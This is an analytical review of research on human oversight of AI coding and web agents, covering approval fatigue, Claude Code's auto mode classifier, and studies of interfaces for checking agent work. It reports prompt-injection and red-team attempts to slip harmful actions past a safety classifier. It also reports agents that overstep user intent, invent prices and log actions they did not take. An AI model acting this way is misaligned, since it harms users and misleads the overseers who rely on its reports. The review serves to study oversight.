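The causal claim seems weaker than the title suggests, because the experimenters controlled how rare the T was but couldn't control who daydreamed. The group with rare Ts also reported clearly more mind wandering only on screens that contained a T. That is strange if boredom caused the mind wandering, because people should have been just as bored on screens without a T.

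The effect has proved hard to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Planting known targets worked better. Becker and colleagues gave 102 students 250 ordinary screens, 10% of which contained a target, and added 50 screens with many more targets and immediate feedback. The students then found more of the rare targets on the ordinary screens, with almost no false alarms. They also searched slightly longer before giving up, for 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

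But the planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often Becker and colleagues planted it. Many countries already require airports to project fake weapons into luggage scans, mainly to train and monitor staff. A software company could plant fake dangerous commands in the same way, but its programmers would improve mainly at spotting the kinds of danger the company had thought of.

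### Warnings that become familiar

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequences. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), using brain scans and eye tracking while people saw computer security warnings over five working days. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and partly recovered overnight. In a second experiment, people installed phone apps for three weeks and had to respond to warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded fewer of these warnings as the weeks passed, though the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

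Doctors face a similar stream of warnings from prescribing software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. An override can be reasonable, since the doctor may already know about the risk and have a good reason to accept it.

Repeating useless alerts may do more harm than exposure to alerts alone. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder, and repeats for the same patient lowered acceptance further. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. If people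 respond to coding agents' approval prompts in the same way, removing the prompts that almost never matter would help more than redesigning the prompt.

Habituation is probably the closest match to what people mean by approval fatigue. Unlike fading attention, it can persist from one day to the next. A programmer who has approved thousands of harmless commands over several months may start the morning well rested and still not read the first prompt.

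### Trust in the machine

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) measured automation bias in students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that pointed out events and was usually right. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students using it responded to the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who worked without the computer. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

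*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of this kind. Both experts and beginners showed the bias, as did both teams and individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. The review also describes complacency, which means checking a reliable machine too rarely. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they normally do for a programmer who answers prompts while thinking about the code.

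A permission prompt implies a recommendation, since the agent chose the command. It also rarely comes with an independent source of information like the students' gauges. To check a command that deletes a folder, the user has to know or find out what the folder contains.

### One dangerous command per tester

Claude Code used to ask for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study of 1,053 testers. An outside research vendor recruited the testers, who were paid to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

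The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of auto mode, an automatic check it wanted to use in place of approval prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
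| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Having a person answer every prompt as well would have added about half a percentage point.

The testers also did worse on the commands that auto mode missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If people and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. So the two seem prone to some of the same mistakes, much as Catalini and colleagues expect when one AI checks another. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one confusing command could account for much of the overlap.

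Anthropic was testing a product that it sells, so its results call for caution. The choice of commands matters most, because a program can easily detect a dangerous command that a person who doesn't know the tool might miss. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to come from chance, and small changes in method probably wouldn't reverse it. But the exact figures depend on what Anthropic counted as clearly dangerous, and a different set of commands could have narrowed the gap.

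### How much of the failure was fatigue

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but preventing it would have closed less than 5% of the gap between people and auto mode. If testers had stayed as careful as they were at the start, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and would still have approved the other 874.

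Part of the drop may not be fatigue either. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report assigning session lengths at random. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and catch 25% of the dangerous commands, while the other 40% click quickly and catch 5%. Together they catch 17%. If the careful testers work slowly and never reach 50 prompts, the late catch rate will be 5% even though nobody has become more tired. This example is extreme, and the research on repeated warnings makes some real decline likely. A better test would plant several commands at random points in each session and follow the same people throughout.

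Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without this false alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′ for the early and late prompts. On the late prompts, testers may have become worse at recognizing danger or just more reluctant to refuse anything.

The other three problems could all have contributed to the poor start. The dangerous command was rare, many testers had probably seen many approval prompts before the study, and the command came from an agent that had been behaving well. Some testers may also have read the command without understanding it. The study can't separate these causes because every tester had the same experience in it.

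The setting probably lowered the catch rate too. Nobody loses anything if an agent deletes a test database, but a programmer working on her own project would suffer the consequences and would know which database the customers use. A careful engineer guarding her own servers would surely stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. It is much less clear whether the average user would, given how such users treat prompts in practice.

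### An approval rate of 97%

People approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve them without reading, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 10 dangerous commands. One user refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless commands she doesn't want. Another refuses 30 prompts at random. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the first user stops every dangerous command, while the second stops 3% of them on average.

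A 97% approval rate would prove that bad commands were getting through only if more than 3% of the prompts deserved a refusal, which seems unlikely. At Gusto, a business software company that uses auto mode, only about 10% of sessions included any blocked actions, and a session can contain dozens of commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But this rate isn't directly comparable with the rate for prompts, because rejecting a plan often just means asking for a different approach. Someone who read both with equal care would probably still reject a much larger share of plans than of prompts.

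Users' settings are stronger evidence that prompts have stopped working for many people. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, which tells the agent to stop asking about a certain type of command. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic found that 5% of these rules allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

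A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. At some point, 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some may have been working in an isolated environment where a mistake would do little harm. Everyone else had no chance at this stage to catch a mistake in a command that no longer triggered a prompt, however carefully they would have read the prompt.

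### An automatic check in place of prompts

Auto mode lets routine actions such as reading a file go ahead and sends riskier ones to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks them. The classifier looks for actions that destroy something, send data outside the user's systems, or go beyond what the user asked for. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

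Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports how a version of the classifier performed on real actions. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. In a separate set of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped what the employee wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

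In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant, so she should be able to catch this mistake. The 1,053 testers had little chance to show this advantage because they weren't working on their own projects. The half a percentage point that people added in the study may therefore understate what an attentive user could add.

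In that post, Anthropic said the change was arguably a step backward for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement" for such review on high-stakes infrastructure. On August 14, 2026, it nonetheless made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The two positions are consistent if few users review carefully, as both the study and the settings data suggest.

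Some users already divide their attention in this way. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's blog. Kai Zhou of Nuro, a self-driving company, uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request for him. Chad Kunsman of Gusto checks each step by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These engineers keep manual approval for much the same actions that the swimming club would want to check, such as sending an email that can't be recalled. Anthropic picked these customers to promote its product, so they may not be typical.

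Removing most prompts should also make the remaining ones easier to take seriously, partly because a larger share of them will concern real danger (see the section on ranking work by risk). No experiment on Claude Code has yet measured whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for signs of harm in real use by examining sessions that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how serious the harm was, from 0 to 10, and how clearly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity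 level Anthropic tested.

These sessions have an advantage over the experiment because the projects and the harm were real, but nobody randomly assigned people to the two modes. If users choose manual approval for their riskiest work, as Kunsman's habit suggests some do, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if users check well. There may also be an opposite bias, because people who leave an agent running for hours give it more opportunities to do damage in a single session.

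The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and five in each caused serious unintended harm. If the system flagged 80 manual sessions and 208 auto mode sessions, including the five harmful ones in each mode, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or the share flagged, so a difference in flagging could explain its figures. The figures do make it unlikely that auto mode is much worse than manual approval, since a large increase in accidents would probably have shown up.

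### The remaining 11%

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, wrote a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that constant confirmations cause fatigue and that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

In the study, people approved about eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did (910 against 116), so agents would have to propose about eight times as many under auto mode before more got through than under manual approval. Anthropic's business customers who use auto mode produce only about 25% more pull requests, and busier teams may also be more likely to choose it. But auto mode could easily let more dangerous commands through for a user who used to read every command carefully, because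 someone who catches 95% of them would miss fewer than half as many as auto mode.

Auto mode checks actions, so it does not reduce the work of checking results, and the extra pull requests still need a reviewer. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, and describes an agent at Nuro that ran from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for an engineer to read in the morning.

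Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it will read. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, and all 720 attempts failed against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no permission checks, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's protection. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research tried to get harmful actions past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo designed these actions to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in normal use could be much lower.

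Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would prefer to run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause serious harm. Limiting access lowers L, the loss from a missed error in the break-even formula, whether or not anyone is paying attention. But someone has to maintain the restrictions. Anthropic notes that an isolated environment needs new configuration for each capability the agent should have, and that any task requiring network access breaks the isolation.

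## User studies of interfaces for reviewing agent work

Even with auto mode, someone has to check the finished work. Some interfaces show reviewers more of what an agent did, or a better-chosen part of it. Researchers have tested several of these interfaces with small groups of people.

One task from these studies involves the Seattle Aquarium. A family with two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, wants to know how much it would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets, if it visits four times in a year. The calculation is simple:

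saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + ticket for the 5-year-old + ticket for the 2-year-old) − price of the passes

An agent has to find the right prices first, so it can do this arithmetic perfectly and still give the wrong answer. If its price for the older child's ticket is off by $5, the answer will be off by $20 and will look just as precise as the correct one.

### What a reviewer can look at

Each design below suits a different kind of error. The examples apply the designs to the aquarium task.

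| Design | What the reviewer sees | Error it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | The steps the agent intends to take | A bad approach, such as taking prices from a travel site |
| Approval of consequential actions | A request to allow one action that is hard to undo | An unwanted action, such as buying the passes |
| Full trace | Every action, with the agent's reasoning and screenshots | Any recorded mistake, such as guessing a child's price |
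| Step summaries | A sentence or two for each group of actions | A wrong turn, such as looking up a different aquarium |
| Flowchart | The main actions as boxes joined by arrows | A missing step, such as never looking up the pass price |
| Cited evidence | The answer, with its claims linked to screenshots | A claim that the source doesn't support |
| Requirements and assumptions | Conditions the answer must meet, and choices the agent made by itself | An unmet condition, or a choice that doesn't fit the family |
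| Evidence the reviewer can manipulate | The live web pages the agent used, with its searches and filters in place | A wrong date, filter or location |

(Some code reviewers also see a risk score, which the section on ranking work by risk covers.)

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, combines several of these designs. It writes its plan as a list of steps in ordinary English, which the user can edit before pressing a button to accept it. For example, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells a certain laptop charger can correct a plan that starts with a search on Amazon. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magentic-UI* that plans written as computer programs would be more flexible but harder for users to understand.

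Magentic-UI's developers labeled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system always requires the user's approval before uploading a file and never requires it before scrolling. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed. Of 12 people who tried the system, several wanted to approve payments, but six thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart.

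Mozannar and colleagues also measured how much a user's help could improve the agent's work. A second AI model played the user and had a human-written plan for every task. The agent completed 51.9% of 162 tasks with the simulated user's help, compared with 30.3% alone, and asked for help in only 10% of them. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The experiment shows that a well-informed helper is valuable, though it provides little evidence on whether a reviewer would notice an error that nobody had pointed out.

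### Ten wrong answers out of twelve

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. Several of the researchers had helped build Magentic-UI, which makes their rather unflattering results more believable.

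In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. They ordered a pizza, collected tuna recipes from a cooking site and worked out the savings on the aquarium passes. They could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. The person and the agent together still got one of nine completed pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers. (The study in the Magentic-UI paper has the same tasks and many of the same quotations, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same 12 people.)

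The most common fault in the aquarium task was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. This happened six times. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three found the correct answer. The aquarium also charges different prices on different days. The three people who spotted this differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices.

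The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants found out, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching the screen at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had explicitly asked for something else. A stricter standard would have judged the two passing answers more harshly.

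The ten wrong answers out of twelve are failures of the person and the agent together, so they don't show how often reviewers catch errors. A better agent would have found the child's price and left less to catch. Participants also knowingly accepted some faults. One saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes but decided that five was "probably good enough". Another noticed that the aquarium prices didn't come from the official website but trusted them anyway.

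The full trace could have exposed many of these faults, but participants found it long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when the answer seemed odd. Reviewing this way catches a missing recipe but not an incorrect ticket price that looks plausible.

A trace can also be wrong. In the one failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart when the cart contained only two, and the participant believed the log.

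### Shorter summaries

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter presentations of a trace. The flowchart showed the main actions in order. The citations design was a short text with underlined claims that the reader could click to see the matching screenshots. The specification listed the task's requirements, with a check mark beside each one the agent had completed, and then the assumptions the agent had made. The original trace remained available.

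Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged completed tasks with each design. Two of the three answers for each design were wrong.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgments on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right judgments on correct answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

The specification's large apparent advantage in exposing errors rests on few judgments, since the percentages in the first row correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23. More importantly, each design had its own tasks, and the researchers hadn't balanced them for difficulty. With only two wrong answers per design, one unusually obvious error could produce most of the gap. People also spent longer on the specification and went back to the original trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart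 and two for the citations). This extra reading may explain some of the extra errors they found.

Half of the participants defended a wrong judgment by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the aquarium task, for example, might show the agent opening the aquarium's website, looking up the ticket and pass prices, and comparing the totals. The flowchart would look the same whether the agent had read the child's price or invented it. The reviewer would be checking a sound method and could miss an error in how the agent carried it out.

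But participants also struggled when a design showed them too little of the process. Some found the specification disjointed, and one had to read the whole trace to make sense of it. The specification did, however, have a place to report problems. One participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, and said the other two designs gave an unjustified impression of confidence.

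### A new interface and false confidence

The third study combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an icon beside a requirement opened the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of Magentic-UI's usual display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

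| | Usual display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when they accepted a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The new interface scored higher only because people wrongly rejected two correct answers with the usual display and none with the new one.

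The change in confidence is more worrying. With the usual display, people felt noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so a reviewer could have gone back to the answers she doubted. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in the wrong and correct answers they accepted.

These results are very uncertain. People accepted only 11 wrong answers with each interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that confidence rose by 0.85 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 (almost no effect) to 1.88 (a very large one). The interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero.

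The check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers placed them by hand based on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly showed a requirement as met, the requirement still got a green check mark. In the aquarium task, a line such as "found the price for a 5-year-old" could get a check mark even though the agent had made the price up, and a reviewer can easily think someone had verified it. However, the study had no version without the marks, so it can't show how much they mattered.

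Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as calculations, which nine of the 12 went over. Checking these correctly may have made them more confident in the whole answer, even when the error was elsewhere.

The study may underestimate how much the interface helps, because many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which would have helped them equally with both displays. In ordinary use, someone checking an agent's work would probably not redo the task, and might then benefit more from good highlights. On the other hand, a real product would need an AI to write the requirements and assumptions, and some of them would be wrong or missing.

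### Pointing to evidence or arguing for the answer

Other experiments have looked at AI systems that answer a question instead of carrying out a long task. They suggest that it matters whether an interface points to evidence or argues for a conclusion. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

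Both shortcuts saved time. People given the three paragraphs judged about as accurately as people given the full article, but people given the explanations were less likely to notice errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained the error instead. This makes the experiment something of a worst case, although an agent that summarizes its own work is usually justifying an answer too.

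*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also reports that when the AI was wrong, showing raters its judgment with its evidence and reasoning roughly halved their odds of labeling an item correctly, compared with giving them no help. When they saw the judgment alone, or evidence without a judgment, any loss of accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, reports that written reasoning made people more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, while highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect.

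A fluent argument probably makes readers less likely to check the source, and checking it is how people find errors. Selected passages also have a weakness, because they can omit relevant evidence. The search in the study by Irons and colleagues looked for paragraphs that resembled the AI's answer, so it could easily miss an exception described in different words. A reviewer of an agent's research report would want passages that might contradict the answer as well as those that support it.

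### Live pages and faster lookups

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a system that reopens the web pages behind an agent's answer as live pages, so the reviewer can change things on them, which a screenshot doesn't allow. A language model picks out the pages that mattered. The software then repeats the agent's searches, clicks and filters so that each page looks as it did to the agent, and marks the relevant parts in red.

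In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches Highland Park by mistake. The reviewer can see the wrong location at the top of the page and change it to Detroit to get the right list, without having to re-enter the price and student settings. HANSEL can also reveal when an answer has no source page, as when an agent relied on its general knowledge to name the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a Philadelphia museum.

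Zhang and colleagues found that agents took about 12 steps per task in 96 recorded tasks, and only about three of those steps were relevant to the final answer. The rest were mostly dead ends, failed clicks and scrolling. HANSEL's selection included 86% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, so a reviewer who relies on it may miss the others.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary chat interface with source links for another four. In one task, similar to the aquarium problem, the same family was considering a membership at the Seattle Children's Museum. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer themselves. This is harder than spotting an error, because someone can see that a price is wrong and still fail to find the right one.

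On the tasks they got right, participants took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the chat interface. The statistical evidence for this time saving is strong for such a small study. Participants also reported less effort with HANSEL. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases (67.9%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (60.7%) without it. The overall difference in accuracy was not significant. Average confidence rose from 4.8 out of 7 with the chat interface to 6.1 with HANSEL.

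The recordings show that with the chat interface, people often spent time repeating the agent's steps in their own browser, or ignored its answer and did the task from scratch. With HANSEL, they finished half of their successful checks without leaving the program. Much of the repeated work was surely wasted, but some of it was an independent check. A few HANSEL users looked only at whether the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted the answer, as people did with the flowchart.

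AgentGUI is a dashboard for people who run several agents at once, and shows each agent at a desk in a cartoon office. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about four recorded runs in which agents trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for medical questions. The questions covered details such as how long the agent had spent on each stage or which files it had produced. Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for that type of agent. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the Hermes Dashboard, although one person's score of 50% lowered the Hermes figure.

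These questions test whether someone can find a fact in a trace. Participants did not have to decide whether the agent had trained the classifier properly or whether its conclusions were true. Finding facts quickly is useful in a review, but someone could answer every question correctly and still miss a badly chosen setting like the one in Epoch's pilot experiment.

AgentGUI also has an AI "manager" that could make check marks more trustworthy. It breaks a task into requirements, compares them with the transcript and the files in the agent's workspace, and sends the agent back if something is missing. In a test with small AI models, one such audit raised one model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. The test measured only whether the required files existed, not their quality. But if a check mark means that a separate program found the file, the reviewer no longer has to rely on the agent's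 claim that it exists.

### Making people think before they accept

A different approach tries to counter automation bias by making checking slightly harder. It uses cognitive forcing functions, which are features that interrupt a quick decision and push the person to think, much as a checklist does in an operating room.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three interfaces that initially withheld an AI's advice, using 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three test versions, people had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

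When the AI's advice about which ingredient to replace was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% of the time in the versions that made them think. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI picked the right one 49% of the time on the same photos, so the versions that made people think recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

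The designs that made people more skeptical seem to have led them to reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Over all the photos, people did equally well with both kinds of design (56% and 57%). Since the skeptical group did better when the advice was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. They also rated the system as more complex, though not as more mentally demanding. People who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so asking users which design they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

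Asking reviewers to decide before they see an agent's answer is hardly practical, because a reviewer who has worked out the aquarium savings herself no longer needs the agent. She could instead write down a question the answer depends on, such as whether prices vary by day. This would take a few seconds and might have led more people to the problem, but none of these studies tried it.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted fault, which carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed.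 A third did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked a button to continue.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the group that imagined a failing step accepted the most, a statistically significant difference. The difference between looking for assumptions and just clicking a button matters more to a designer, but it was not statistically significant.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that people who looked for assumptions gave less accurate verdicts than people who just clicked the button. However, it also found that faulty drafts were easier to judge than sound ones, while the raw data show the opposite. The analysis may have swapped "accurate" and "inaccurate". If so, the assumptions exercise would look better than no exercise, but someone would need to check the data to confirm this.

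The exercises don't seem to have been very tiring. All four groups reported similar overall mental effort, though participants found looking for assumptions easier than doing both exercises. They rated doing both as the most helpful, even though it had no clear advantage in catching faults.

In the break-even example, an exercise that adds two minutes to a 20-minute check would be worth the extra time if it raised the catch rate by about two percentage points without making reviewers reject more good work. But it would cut a reviewer's daily capacity from 18 items to about 16.

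### What a faster check is worth

HANSEL cut checking time by about 22%. In the break-even example, a fall of about four percentage points in the catch rate would cancel that saving.

Neither HANSEL's study nor the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could detect a small change, in either direction, in the share of wrong answers that reviewers catch. With a conventional statistical test, a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would require about 350 wrong answers per interface, and the two studies had 28 and 24. It's quite possible that live pages or lists of assumptions help people judge better, but so far there is much stronger evidence that they help people find their way around a trace.

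Reviewing was also easier than in a normal job. In both studies, half of the answers were wrong and participants knew that their task was to judge them. An agent that is right 95% of the time would give a reviewer far fewer errors to find, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Sessions took about an hour and covered eight answers. None of these studies followed reviewers through a full working day, so nobody knows whether a better display would slow the drop in catches that Anthropic's study found over a session, or whether people would come to approve a column of green check marks as automatically as they approve permission prompts.

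## Experiments on whether human involvement improves the result

The break-even formula for delegating work assumes that whatever a person redoes by hand is correct. That is reasonable when the person is better at the task than the agent, but when the agent is better, a correction can make good work worse. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer fixes 90% of its faults but spoils 5% of its sound work. Of 100 items, 5 are faulty before the review and an average of 5.25 are faulty after it.

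### Better models, same grades

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested how people's work changes as the AI models they use improve. The participants were more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. All had at least a year's experience in their field, and about 90% of applicants failed a screening survey. Merali randomly assigned each participant to use one of 13 AI models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or to work without AI.

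The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. They included analyzing a website test, choosing a steel supplier and planning a cosmetics company's response to a viral complaint. Professionals with more than five years' experience graded the submissions from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or higher.

Merali also had models do some of the tasks alone and graded their work by the same standard. This comparison leaves out what Merali calls agentic tasks, which required outside tools such as a spreadsheet program.

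| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.52 |
| People with AI (all models together) | 4.34 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to just above 6 |

People working with AI earned an average grade of about 4.3 whether their model was weak or strong. They scored higher than the weaker models working alone, but lower than the strongest. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, the model's grade when working alone rose by 0.51 points, while the grade of people using it changed by −0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change.

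The second estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.27, which is consistent with people passing on half of the improvement but not all of it. Each model's average is also based on few grades, about 10 for a model working alone and 13 for people using it, so the general pattern is more reliable than any one model's average.

The evidence that stronger models saved more time is weaker than it looks. Merali reports that each year of progress in AI cut the time per task by 8%, but this calculation treats people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, so some of the 8% comes from having any AI at all. Among people who had AI, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time per task, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31).

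### Working with AI is different from reviewing it

Merali's participants used a chatbot while doing a task rather than deciding whether to accept a finished report, so the experiment doesn't measure a catch rate. Some participants may have asked their model narrower questions or written much of the text themselves, and so never seen an answer as good as the one it gave when it got the whole task at once. Others may have received an excellent draft and made it worse. The grades can't distinguish between these cases.

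Approving a report that scores 6 leaves it at 6. The experiment is therefore evidence of the risk when reviewers rewrite reports, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who only accept or reject them. It also undermines a common reason for keeping people involved, the belief that a professional's contribution will at least do no harm.

One of the tasks did resemble a review of AI output. Managers had to correct an analyst's report on Greece, probably written by an AI, whose figures didn't match two reports from the International Monetary Fund. But Merali classed this task as agentic, so the comparison with AI alone excludes it. Across all the agentic tasks, grades were 0.27 points higher with access to AI, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

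Editing a finished draft is closer to review. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people revised human-written and AI-written scientific abstracts, making an average of about 300 edits per abstract. The revisions did not improve overall quality. The AI-written abstracts became more concise but got worse on another measure of style. These measures assess the writing, so correcting a false result in an abstract would do little to improve its scores.

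### When people misjudge the AI

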